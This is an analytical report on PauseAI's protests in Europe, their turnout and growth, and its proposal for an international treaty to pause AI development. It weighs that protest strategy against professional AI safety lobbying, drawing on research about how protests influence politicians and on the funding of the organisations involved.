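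PauseAI UK organised this march, and the reports do not mention Pull the Plug or any other partner. The three marchers who spoke to Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, talked mainly about superintelligence and human extinction. One of them, Chris, 33, also considered cyber security important but said the most dangerous systems posed an extra risk. Three interviews cannot represent a crowd of hundreds, but these marchers' concerns seem closer to PauseAI's own message than the mixture of concerns in February.

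Nobody appears to have published a more exact figure. Yeni Şafak also reported "hundreds", but it and A News are both Turkish outlets and may have relied on the same agency reporting. Both also said that "more than 300" people had marched in February, in wording very close to PauseAI's press release. Neither said that the figure came from the organisers, so readers could mistake it for an independent count.

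Miller put PauseAI UK's share of the February crowd at a little over 150. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the group may have brought out more people in November. That would be the best available sign that the summer's events increased its turnout as well as its mailing list, but a difference of perhaps 50 people is well within the error of either estimate.

### Growth since 2023

PauseAI UK has suggested that its protests double in size every seven months. A commenter on its annual review calculated that, at that rate, the February crowd of 300 would become 600 by October 2026 and about 10,000 by early 2029. He also questioned how much could be concluded from so few protests. Miller largely agreed, and said he had meant only to show that protests were growing at an increasing rate, not that seven months was a reliable figure. He also accepted that a joint march might exaggerate the trend,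 although sign-ups through PauseAI's own page had risen similarly.

On that trend, about 700 people would have marched in November. "Hundreds" could mean 700, but it could also mean 300, in which case the crowd had not grown since February. Growth between 2025 and 2026 is much clearer, because even the lowest estimate for the February march is about three times the highest estimate for the DeepMind protest.

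London is the only European city with enough figures to show a trend. Miller says it has consistently had the world's largest AI protests since 2023, partly because of its many AI researchers and safety organisations. These give PauseAI UK a pool of potential supporters that few other chapters have. Protests in Berlin or The Hague may not have grown at the same rate.

PauseAI remains very small compared with established movements in the same cities. On 1 February 2024, during a meeting of EU leaders, farmers drove roughly a thousand tractors into Brussels and lit fires on Place du Luxembourg. Two years later, PauseAI's demonstration on the same square drew about 100 people, many of whom were probably in Brussels for a conference. PauseAI lacks the farmers' advantages of a large, organised profession and an income to defend, and it has to recruit strangers one by one to prevent a harm that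 has not happened.

The table below covers the known European protests by PauseAI, its chapters and their partners. It leaves out the French protests of spring 2026, which have no firm dates or figures.

| Date | City | Occasion | Headcount | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | London | Launch of the campaign, at Google DeepMind | 2 | Loubser |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels | Launch of the campaign, at Microsoft | None known | – |
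| 8 and 29 June 2023 | London | Appeals to the British government | None known | – |
| 13 and 18 July 2023 | London | UN Security Council meeting on AI | None known | – |
| 11 August 2023 | The Hague | None apparent | None known | – |
| 21 October 2023 | London, The Hague, Copenhagen | Bletchley summit | None known | – |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Bletchley summit | None known | – |
| 13 May 2024 | London and other cities | Seoul summit | About 20 in London | Wired |
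| 21 November 2024 | London | San Francisco meeting of AI testing institutes | None known | – |
| 7–11 February 2025 | London, Paris, Brussels and other cities | Paris summit | About 20 in London | Jones |
| 30 June 2025 | London | Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro; end of PauseCon | A "few dozen" to about 60 | Transformer (lower figure) |
| 13 December 2025 | Amsterdam | ASML's role in making AI chips | About 25 | PauseAI |
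| 23 February 2026 | Brussels | End of PauseCon | About 100 | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | London | Demand that AI companies' heads support a pause | "A couple of hundred" | MIT Technology Review |
| | | | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| | | | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| | | | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug |
| September 2026 | Paris, London, Berlin | Week of Coxon's warning | None known | – |
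| 14 November 2026 | Paris | Trump–Xi meeting | About 100 | Pause IA, in La Nación |
| 14 November 2026 | Berlin | Trump–Xi meeting | None known | – |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Call for tighter regulation | "Hundreds" | A News |

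## PauseAI's case for public pressure

PauseAI's leaders see protests, emails and meetings as ways to show politicians that organised voters care about AI and will consider it when they vote. They do not expect a few hundred marchers to change a government's mind, but they argue that a treaty to pause AI would become possible if enough governments faced pressure from organised voters.

### From a summit to a treaty

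In its May 2023 press release for the first Brussels protest, PauseAI argued that neither companies nor countries would stop alone, so governments would have to hold a summit and agree to impose a pause. Meindertsma made the same argument to Euronews the following month.

The British government soon announced an AI safety summit. According to PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, the announcement came five weeks after the group's first protest, but the gap was less than three weeks. It came closer to five weeks after 5 May, when the group announced that protest, according to its *FAQ*.

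In May 2024, PauseAI appealed to the ministers who were about to meet at a summit in Seoul. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) quotes the group's aim of convincing "the few powerful individuals (ministers)". Governments were now meeting regularly, so PauseAI wanted them to use the meetings to negotiate a treaty.

By February 2026, PauseAI wanted the EU to start those negotiations itself. Meindertsma had earlier wanted the pause to last until developers could build "provably safe" systems, but in Brussels PauseAI asked only for "demonstrable progress in AI safety and alignment research", which is much easier to achieve. It also changed the limit on development from GPT-4 to "the current state of the art". Companies had passed GPT-4 long before, so the new limit is more realistic, but it rises every year that governments fail to agree.

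The London marchers addressed company chiefs five days later. This was consistent with PauseAI's long-held doubt that companies would stop voluntarily, because the promise it wanted would take effect only if every competitor stopped too. PauseAI noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he would support a pause in principle. It saw similar statements from his competitors as a first step towards binding international rules.

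### An international agency for AI

The most detailed version of the treaty is PauseAI's (2024) standing proposal, dated October. Every member of the United Nations would sign it and help set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's approval for large training runs and for releasing models.

Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it met any of these conditions:

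- It has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. A model above that threshold is presumed to pose large-scale risks, and its maker has extra duties. PauseAI's proposal would require the maker to stop unless it could guarantee safety.

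The agency would also have to approve smaller training runs. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, fewer than OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in medical images, would be exempt from the ban on powerful models. Independent testers would check models for dangerous capabilities before release. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the ban on more powerful systems would be permanent.

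To catch cheats, inspectors could visit data centres and chip factories, track AI chips, monitor electricity use and encourage whistleblowers. This is plausible while training a leading model takes a huge number of chips. However, PauseAI expects the cost to fall until someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing better training methods and on making faster hardware. It argues that governments could enforce the publishing limits in the same way as bans on illegal pornography. These controls, which PauseAI's supporters rarely mention at protests, would affect many university researchers and computer makers with no connection to the leading laboratories.

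PauseAI UK would also let any sufficiently large group of countries veto the release of a superhuman system, so that countries afraid of missing out on its benefits could bargain for a share. Once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control any such system before release and could use it to enforce the treaty. This would give one organisation extraordinary power. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* warns that centralising AI development in one organisation creates a single point of failure, and says that PauseAI does not propose it. An agency that controlled superhuman AI without developing it would have much the same weakness.

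### Why a persuaded politician may do nothing

Da Rui and Fournes explain their strategy with the example of an imaginary MEP. A policy expert from ControlAI gives her an excellent briefing on the dangers of AI. She more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital, start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and put her ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait. She tells herself that if the issue really mattered, her voters would be writing to her about it.

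Now suppose that for six months before the same briefing, many of her constituents have made it clear that they care. The expert's argument is no better, but she can now defend acting on it to her colleagues and expect it to win her some votes at the next election. Da Rui and Fournes say they saw this problem in Brussels, where the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

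They also think politicians fear being wrong alone. Fournes used to work in quantitative finance, where fund managers can blame the market if they lose money along with everyone else, but risk losing clients if they are the only ones to lose money. A politician who warns about AI before her colleagues do takes a similar risk, but a visible movement would mean she wasn't alone.

A treaty needs this to happen in several countries. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

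1. Enough public support that leaders gain politically by signing.
2. Agreement among experts and other influential people that a pause is right.
3. Political will in several major powers, so that staying out becomes unattractive.
4. A technical and legal plan that governments can put into effect.
5. An organisation ready to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI hopes to help with the first, third and fifth, and leaves the others mainly to experts and policy organisations. The fifth explains why it wants to build up its groups before a crisis. Da Rui and Fournes use the writers Mark and Paul Engler's phrase "moment of the whirlwind" to describe a brief surge in which far more people want to take part than a movement normally attracts. They expect that only a movement that is already organised will make use of such a surge.

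PauseAI UK describes two ways public pressure might work in Britain. In one, it has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 for each member of parliament, who call and write whenever a politician deals with AI. (Twenty for each of the 650 members would be 13,000.) The model for this is the American sugar lobby, which once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. In the other, protests keep doubling until a serious AI accident brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations.

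A commenter on PauseAI UK's annual review put the chance of the second scenario at roughly 0.5 per cent. He multiplied a 50 per cent chance that the growth continues by a 10 per cent chance of a suitable warning event and a 10 per cent chance that the government gives way. The inputs are guesses, but the odds fall quickly when a plan needs several uncertain things to happen. The first scenario does not need a disaster, but it does need about 10,000 volunteers, and Miller could fairly reliably count on about a hundred before the autumn.

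### Four signals and four roles

Da Rui and Fournes rely on the American sociologist Charles Tilly to explain what impresses politicians. Tilly argued that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens. United protesters want the same thing, and committed ones give up time or comfort for it and seem likely to return.

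PauseAI's leaders think a large body of supporters can supply most of this, showing numbers by its size, unity by its consistent demand for a pause, and commitment by the effort people make to contact their representatives. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person can provide much of the worthiness. Da Rui and Fournes use this division to answer the worry that a mass movement will send politicians thousands of badly written letters. They think the letters only have to show that voters care, because making the argument is the experts' job.

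Da Rui and Fournes take their account of the wider movement from Bill Moyer, an American activist who held that successful movements need people in four roles. "Citizens" make a concern respectable, and da Rui and Fournes place AI safety's scientists and science communicators in this role. "Reformers" work inside institutions, as do ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that drafts treaty texts. "Rebels" force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. PauseAI counts itself among the "change agents", who organise ordinary people and build coalitions.

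Da Rui and Fournes say they use protests to show how many people care and how seriously, though many people would call a protest group rebels. They want the protests to look mainstream, because a group with a reputation for sabotage would make it harder for ordinary people to voice the same concern. They rightly call Moyer's scheme a heuristic. It is useful for dividing up work, but it cannot show that an AI movement without a large protest group would fail.

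### An experiment with Belgian politicians

Tilly's claim is easier to test. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested it on 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of national and regional parliaments, 12 ministers and six party leaders. Researchers visited them in their Brussels offices between March and May 2015. Almost two-thirds of those contacted took part, a high rate for such busy people.

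Each politician watched two fictional television news reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum policy. The demand was always the same, but the researchers varied the protesters. The crowd numbered either about 500, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, more than expected. It either had a single message or also included people demonstrating for peace in Syria. The protesters either stayed calm or broke shop windows. They either had no further plans or were holding their second protest, with a third arranged for the following week.

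After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how important the issue was, how much they agreed with the protesters and how willing they were to act. The table shows how many points each quality added to each rating. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Quality | Importance | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Unity | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
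| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A protest with all four qualities raised politicians' willingness to act from 4.2 to 5.3, but their existing views mattered far more. The predicted score was 9.5 for a French-speaking, left-wing asylum specialist who fully supported asylum seekers, and 2.2 for a politician with the opposite traits. However, Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that protests worked better on sympathetic politicians than on hostile ones.

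This is good evidence for the direction of PauseAI's argument, since real politicians became more willing to act when a crowd was large and united. It also gives PauseAI a reason to keep its demand simple, because a divided crowd impressed the politicians less even though hardly anyone in Belgian politics opposed peace in Syria. The mixture of complaints on the London march in February 2026 therefore probably weakened its message. There is weaker evidence that protesters' commitment, one of the signals PauseAI relies on most, influences politicians, although it made them somewhat more likely to mention the protest to colleagues.

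A bigger problem is that the researchers' small protest had 500 people, more than the usual estimates for any PauseAI protest in Europe up to the London march in February 2026, and five times as many as in Brussels that week. They compared protests only with other protests, so their results cannot show whether a crowd of 100 has more effect than no crowd. They also changed crowd size and expectations together, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects, though a small group that beats its own forecast might gain something.

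Wouters and Walgrave tested only one issue, asylum, in one country, and they asked politicians what they might do but didn't track what they later did. They called for others to repeat the experiment, and suspected that protests on newer issues would have larger effects because most politicians already had firm views on asylum. AI seems to be one of those newer issues, but there is no known repeat of the experiment with AI protests or with MEPs.

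Wouters (2019) later turned from politicians to citizens in *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, adding diversity to Tilly's list and arguing that people respond more favourably to a varied crowd. Leuschner (2024) designed a comparison of how politicians react to a protest's size, its peacefulness and whether they can act on its demands. She argues that policy is more likely to change if politicians meet protesters or promote their issue within their own parties. In *Does citizen activism really affect the actions of elected officials?*, published in The Conversation, American researchers looked at legislators' votes, a tougher test than stated intentions. They found that citizens can make themselves heard "at least some of the time".

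### Opinion polls and the people who act

PauseAI says in its *Theory of Change* that "by far most people already want AI to be slowed down". But the polls in its standing proposal, which put support for a pause at 64 and 69 per cent, are American, and so was the survey in its first Brussels press release. An MEP can learn very little from them about her own voters. A recent European poll on the same question would be much better evidence, but PauseAI's main statements of its case do not cite one.

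Even a large majority in European polls would not by itself put pressure on politicians, because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. In a comment on the post by da Rui and Fournes, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalled his first meeting with a politician's staff, who told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that about four-fifths of Australians worried about AI's negative effects. He later concluded that people can be worried without contacting anyone.

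Da Rui and Fournes cite research that helps explain the gap. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. The main difference was that those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to have friends taking part and experience of organising. The two groups differed much less in how strongly they believed. If the same is true of AI, PauseAI will grow faster by recruiting its volunteers' friends than by making more strangers afraid of AI.

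The pool of potential supporters is large. Even if only one British adult in a hundred wanted a pause, that would be more than half a million people, but the February march in London drew only about one in 1,800 of them. The French chapter, which da Rui and Fournes present as a model for the others, had just over a hundred paying members by mid-2026.

PauseAI's leaders blame a lack of money. They say they have spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and Fournes is at least 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would let them build a large and effective movement within two years. He may be right, but PauseAI has not yet had a budget of that size, so his prediction is untested.

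### What the email campaigns produced

In 2026 PauseAI introduced Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to their representatives in under a minute. Each chapter chooses which politicians to target.

Twelve chapters took part in PauseAI's first federation-wide campaign, which was timed for the summit in India. According to da Rui and Fournes, supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and added thousands of signatures to a petition. In a second campaign, about jobs, people sent more than 1,000 emails to selected decision-makers, by the French chapter's estimate. The chapter also collected over seventy personal accounts and recruited six partner organisations.

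These totals are respectable for a small movement, but fewer people than emails may have taken part, because one person can write to several politicians. If "thousands" meant 5,000, the average would be about 360 emails per country, shared among all the politicians on the list. PauseAI has not reported how many politicians replied or changed their position as a result. When da Rui and Fournes wrote their post, PauseAI was still setting up software to record responses.

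Activoice also makes each email weaker evidence of commitment, one of Tilly's signals. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians notice constituents who find out whom to write to and think about what to say. The tool saves people most of that trouble. PauseAI accepts the weaker signal for larger numbers, which had the bigger effect in the Belgian experiment. Still, a single careful letter can sometimes achieve more. One volunteer in Tasmania wrote to a member of parliament and was offered a meeting, according to the Australian co-founder.

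### Europe's hold on the chip supply

Pressure on European politicians will achieve little unless Europe can influence companies based elsewhere. PauseAI argues that it can, through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. PauseAI claims that if any one of these companies stopped, the whole AI industry would have to pause. According to PauseAI, Fournes told MEPs in February 2026 that this leverage "already exists" and that ASML's machines also depend on precision optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany.

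He is right that nobody else can supply these machines, but a halt in sales would not produce a pause by itself. Chipmakers would keep using the machines they already own, and AI companies would keep training models on the chips in their data centres. Growth would slow, perhaps sharply after a few years. ASML could disrupt chip production sooner by refusing to maintain its machines, but that would also affect advanced chips for phones and ordinary computers.

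National governments grant export licences, so the decision would fall mainly to the Dutch government, with Germany having a say over the optical components. The MEPs whom Fournes addressed could only urge those governments to act. The Dutch government has used this power before, when it refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, but the United States strongly encouraged that decision. Using the power against American AI companies would be far more difficult, because ASML depends on American components and the United States could retaliate.

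Fournes also offered two precedents for acting without American support. He said that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had changed how companies around the world handle personal data. Both show that a framework can survive without the United States. But countries set their own targets under the Paris agreement and face no penalty for missing them, whereas PauseAI wants a treaty that can stop a training run. The GDPR is a closer parallel, because companies obey it to keep their European customers. The EU could similarly bar models trained in breach of a pause, and companies would then have to choose between the European market and staying ahead.

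### Whether governments could agree to a pause

Some critics think no such treaty is possible. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that many people find a global pause politically unpalatable because dangerous AI may be a long way off and existing AI can do a lot of good. It instead proposes a treaty that governments would agree to in advance and that would restrict development only under certain conditions.

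PauseAI replies that advanced AI is not inevitable, because building it takes highly paid engineers and an unbroken supply of very complex hardware. Da Rui and Fournes add that the belief in inevitability is partly self-fulfilling, since people who think a pause is impossible don't try to bring one about. PauseAI also points out that governments have used treaties to ban blinding laser weapons and CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. But industry could replace CFCs and few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas advanced AI promises its owners much more money and power. Da Rui and Fournes accept this difference. They say that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement, but that the incentives to continue with AI are so strong that a treaty will need one.

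Another answer, from Fournes, is that the pause is an instrument and PauseAI's "real product" is the organised constituency, which could also support red lines, an international agency or better inspections. This makes the strategy less risky, because PauseAI could do some good without getting a pause. It also makes the strategy harder to judge, since almost any new AI rule could count as partial success.

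Other critics doubt that a pause could be enforced. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that the weakness behind the order could be reproduced in competitors' systems. The article concludes that no single regulator controls the AI race. PauseAI would agree, which is why it wants an international agency. The article also raises the problem of verifying what a model can do. PauseAI's proposed inspectors could partly avoid this problem by counting chips and measuring computing power, but only while powerful models need a lot of both.

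A pause might make AI more dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's 2023 summary of the debate, describes the fear that chips would keep improving during a six-month pause and that companies would then rush to use them. AI would then advance in one sudden jump instead of gradual steps that give people time to find faults. PauseAI wants a pause with no fixed end, which would delay the jump but could make it larger if the treaty collapsed. Its proposed limits on hardware would reduce this risk but would require much wider controls.

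The same summary includes the best-known objection, that China might take the lead if only America paused. PauseAI answers that it wants a treaty China would also sign. Its leaders say that China regulates AI strictly and, according to the *FAQ*, was the only country to mention a possible pause at the UN Security Council's 2023 meeting on AI. Da Rui and Fournes add that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and that China's 2025 safety framework covers the risk of losing control of AI. They argue that American talk of a race encourages China to join one.

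This evidence makes Chinese participation conceivable, but a government can strictly control chatbots and still want the most powerful AI for itself. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. The United States may be just as great an obstacle. At the India summit in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Fournes answered that American administrations change and that a treaty should be ready when they do.

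PauseAI's documents are inconsistent about whether countries should act alone. Da Rui and Fournes say they never ask for a unilateral pause, but the 2024 proposal says individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" stop now. *Mitigating pause failures* warns that if one country stopped, a less cooperative one might build the first human-level AI. The *Theory of Change* calls the plan to stop the chip supply "unilateral". That plan could help China in particular, because Chinese companies already do without ASML's best machines, so a ban on selling them would mainly affect the factories that supply China's American competitors.

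PauseAI would be more convincing on China if it had supporters there. Da Rui and Fournes want to build chapters and partnerships across Asia to show that people in rival countries would rather cooperate than race. By mid-2026 they had contacts in the region but no organised groups.

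## The case for professional lobbying

Professional AI safety lobbyists try to change policy by working directly with the people who write it. They brief politicians, answer public consultations, suggest wording for laws and recommend experts. Supporters think a few well-prepared specialists can achieve more than a crowd, because how much a law restrains a company often depends on definitions and thresholds that few voters read. Negotiators usually settle those details in private, with advice from people they already trust.

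### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use, so the developer of a model with no single purpose might have escaped most of the law. That summer the Future of Life Institute asked legislators to extend the Act to general-purpose systems and to widen its ban on manipulative AI.

In the next draft, in November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed instead to leave general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone sold them for a purpose the Act covered. By December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council had agreed that some of the high-risk duties should apply to these systems. Parliament added its own rules for the underlying models in June 2023.

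In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The French AI company Mistral, whose advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O, opposed strict rules. On the other side, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy in Brussels, had proposed duties that increase in tiers with a model's capabilities. The final law has two tiers of binding duties. It spares the makers of open-source models some of the paperwork, unless their models are among the most powerful.

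| What the Future of Life Institute requested | What the final law contains |
|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose systems | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| A ban on every manipulative technique | A ban on subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques |
| A ban that covers harm to society | A ban that covers significant harm to individuals and groups |

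The institute made its main request more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any voters knew what a general-purpose model was. This is good evidence that specialists can raise a problem before the public notices it, but weaker evidence that they won the argument, because ChatGPT soon made the gap in the law obvious. The open-source exemption also suggests that companies could use the same method. PauseAI wants to stop companies from training more powerful models, and none of these rules does that.

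Independent experts then spent more than nine months drafting the Code of Practice, with written comments from hundreds of organisations. Demonstrators could have shown them that people were worried but could hardly have helped them choose between two versions of a paragraph on outside testing.

### Gaining access to officials

It takes years to train people for this work and introduce them to officials. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists support for the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy. Before the Paris summit, the institute also ran a series of "AI safety breakfasts" in the city. Imane Bello, who led its work on the summits, opened the series in July 2024 with Stuart Russell as her guest. Officials can ask a leading researcher basic questions more easily at a breakfast than at a protest. Despite these meetings, the French hosts gave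 safety little attention at the summit.

Volunteers usually begin with much less preparation. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalled spending about six hours on his first email to a politician. At his first meeting, a staff member told him that policy on the most capable AI systems was not the politician's department. He had no good answer and left "confused and demoralised". A professional would probably have known which minister or committee was responsible, or what the politician could still do. The Australian chapter now offers to send an experienced volunteer with a beginner.

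In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models without a mass movement behind the decision, which seems to favour the insiders. In the discussion beneath the post by da Rui and Fournes, a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, argued that people in the field with White House contacts had much more leverage than a protest group. Fournes conceded that it would be "too strong a claim" to say politicians never act without public pressure. But he replied that another government can cancel such an order overnight, and that a lasting treaty would have to survive changes of government.

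Fournes's distinction is sound, because suspending one company's models is far easier than persuading rival powers to stop development for years. There is also no sign that safety lobbyists brought about the suspension. It shows that a few officials can act quickly, but not that lobbyists can get them to.

### Whether a demand for a halt puts officials off

A lobbyist may want something modest, such as outside testing before a model is released. If an official associates AI safety with stopping progress, the lobbyist may have to spend the meeting explaining that they aren't asking for that. The CeSIA commenter wanted a treaty that would at least give governments the capacity to pause, but thought there were "much more palatable ways" to present the idea to policymakers than the word "pause".

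The same commenter supported funding PauseAI. Its French chapter had publicly challenged a well-known AI sceptic, Luc Julia, in a way that would have been difficult for an organisation like CeSIA. The commenter was puzzled that many people agreed with slowing AI down but did not seem to want to be associated with PauseAI.

Two appeals from 2025 illustrate the problem. PauseAI reported in September that over 700 people had signed its statement calling for a treaty. That autumn, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, had signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute for a moratorium on superintelligence.

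Both appeals asked for a halt, so that demand cannot explain why one attracted about seventy times as many signatures. The institute had more money, more famous contacts and years of practice with open letters. Its 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause also did not prevent legislators from adopting binding rules for general-purpose models nine months later. The evidence suggests an organisation's reputation matters more than whether it asks for a halt, though officials may be harder to win over than people signing a letter online. Research on other movements has found that radical groups can help or harm moderate ones.

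Some professionals draft the kind of treaty that PauseAI marches for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available. PauseAI UK generally defers to the institute on treaty wording and enforcement.

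PauseAI UK also lobbies for smaller measures that an official could support without supporting a pause. It has proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a way to notify the government's AI Security Institute of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. It also campaigns for a law to make developers more liable for harm, which it considers the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass soon.

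### What each side can spend

The sums below cover different periods and activities, but they differ by enough that a rough comparison is still useful. The last two come from the EU Transparency Register, a public database where organisations declare what they spend on lobbying EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, added up the technology industry's entries in October 2025.

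| Organisation | Amount | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 | All spending from 2023 to mid-2026 | Da Rui and Fournes |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | Staff and activities | PauseAI UK |
| ControlAI | Roughly ten times PauseAI's budget | Operating budget | Fournes |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million | All spending in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants | Future of Life Institute's *Finances* |
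| Meta | About €10 million a year | EU lobbying | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl |
| Technology industry | About €151 million a year | EU lobbying on all digital policy | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl |

At its 2025 rate, the Future of Life Institute spends as much in five days as PauseAI spent in three years. Excluding its grants to others, it takes about eleven days. The institute's media and outreach alone cost $5.8 million. However, it works on more than European AI policy, and its accounts do not break down spending by region.

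The technology industry's spending is a problem for professional AI safety lobbyists too. Companies spend more than three times as much on lobbying the EU as the institute spends on everything worldwide. They also know how their own products work, so officials need to talk to them. The best argument against relying on lobbying alone is that this money and expertise help companies most in private meetings, whereas a large crowd of voters is harder for them to match.

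PauseAI's small budget shows how far it is from professional lobbying. In late 2025, it tried to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month in 2026. It also lists more than €40,000 in small grants for volunteers' projects and $10,000 a month in free advertising through Google's program for charities, although it had protested outside the offices of Google's AI laboratory.

### After the money was due to run out

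In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's money would last until October. PauseAI's leaders soon added that a significant new donation should keep it going for another two months. If the money ran out after that, they planned to rely on volunteers again.

PauseAI Global could fund its British chapter, PauseAI UK, only until the end of June, because chapters were now supposed to raise their own money. In an appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK said it could last about three months at its lowest level of spending. It had raised around £13,000 from individuals in two months. At that rate it would collect about £78,000 a year, more than three-quarters of its usual budget, although people often give more during an emergency appeal.

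The French and British chapters both organised marches in November, so the movement continued past the October deadline. The marches are weak evidence about the central team's finances, because a chapter can hold a march with volunteers and its own donations. The central team is not known to have announced that it closed or gave up its paid posts.

The Future of Life Institute has more secure funding than PauseAI. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave it a large donation in 2021, and it keeps part of the money as an endowment. In 2025 it raised little money and used these funds to cover the shortfall. A lobbyist with this support can follow a law for several years, while PauseAI's organisers have had to plan from one fundraising appeal to the next.

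### Shared funders, speakers and board members

Some of PauseAI's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for changes to the AI Act. When PauseAI announced the grant in September 2025, it advertised four paid jobs, including a policy director and leaders for the British and French chapters. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a separate grant of $200,000 to Elmore's organisation.

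The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes a programme of up to $5 million for grassroots organising among the public and groups such as trade unions and religious communities. The institute justifies the funding by arguing that many lawmakers understand the risks but "do not feel sufficient pressure to take action", particularly when large technology companies are lobbying them. PauseAI makes nearly the same argument. The programme could pay for large protests, but it favoured experienced organisers and required evidence that a project would work.

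Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software entrepreneur on the Future of Life Institute's board, also connects it to PauseAI. His money is distributed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller donor to PauseAI. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the expected total for one round at $34.92 million. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, whose work PauseAI wants to stop. The institute refuses donations from AI companies and applies the same conflict-of-interest policy to all five directors. There is no sign that Tallinn has softened PauseAI's demands, but a movement with so few large donors would struggle to replace one.

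PauseAI's board also has a link to professional policy work. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, its three unpaid members are Meindertsma, the treasurer Michiel van den Ingh and the secretary Otto Barten. Barten's other organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, has promoted the conditional treaty, a more moderate proposal that would restrict AI development only in certain circumstances.

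The two camps also share speakers. Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, and Stuart Russell spoke at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who has worked closely with ControlAI, spoke at the first PauseCon. PauseAI UK and ControlAI planned a joint launch party in London for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A leader of PauseAI Germany says his chapter works closely with ControlAI there. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* praised an article by ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, on the need for a global movement against superintelligence.

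The sharpest public criticism from other safety advocates concerns PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, an American AI policy specialist, accused Elmore of making personal attacks on him and others in the field, and said this made it hard to work with her organisation. He said he would not donate to PauseAI Global either while it shared the name. A PauseAI US employee defended Elmore for telling people it is wrong to join AI companies. The dispute is American, but European chapters share the name and need the trust of some of the same people.

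### Whether someone else could take over the movement

A commenter on the post by da Rui and Fournes passed on a warning from a private group chat: "Do not conquer what you cannot defend." The objection was that PauseAI wants to build a large body of political support, but its organisers are not highly skilled politicians, so more skilled people could take control of that support and use it for something else.

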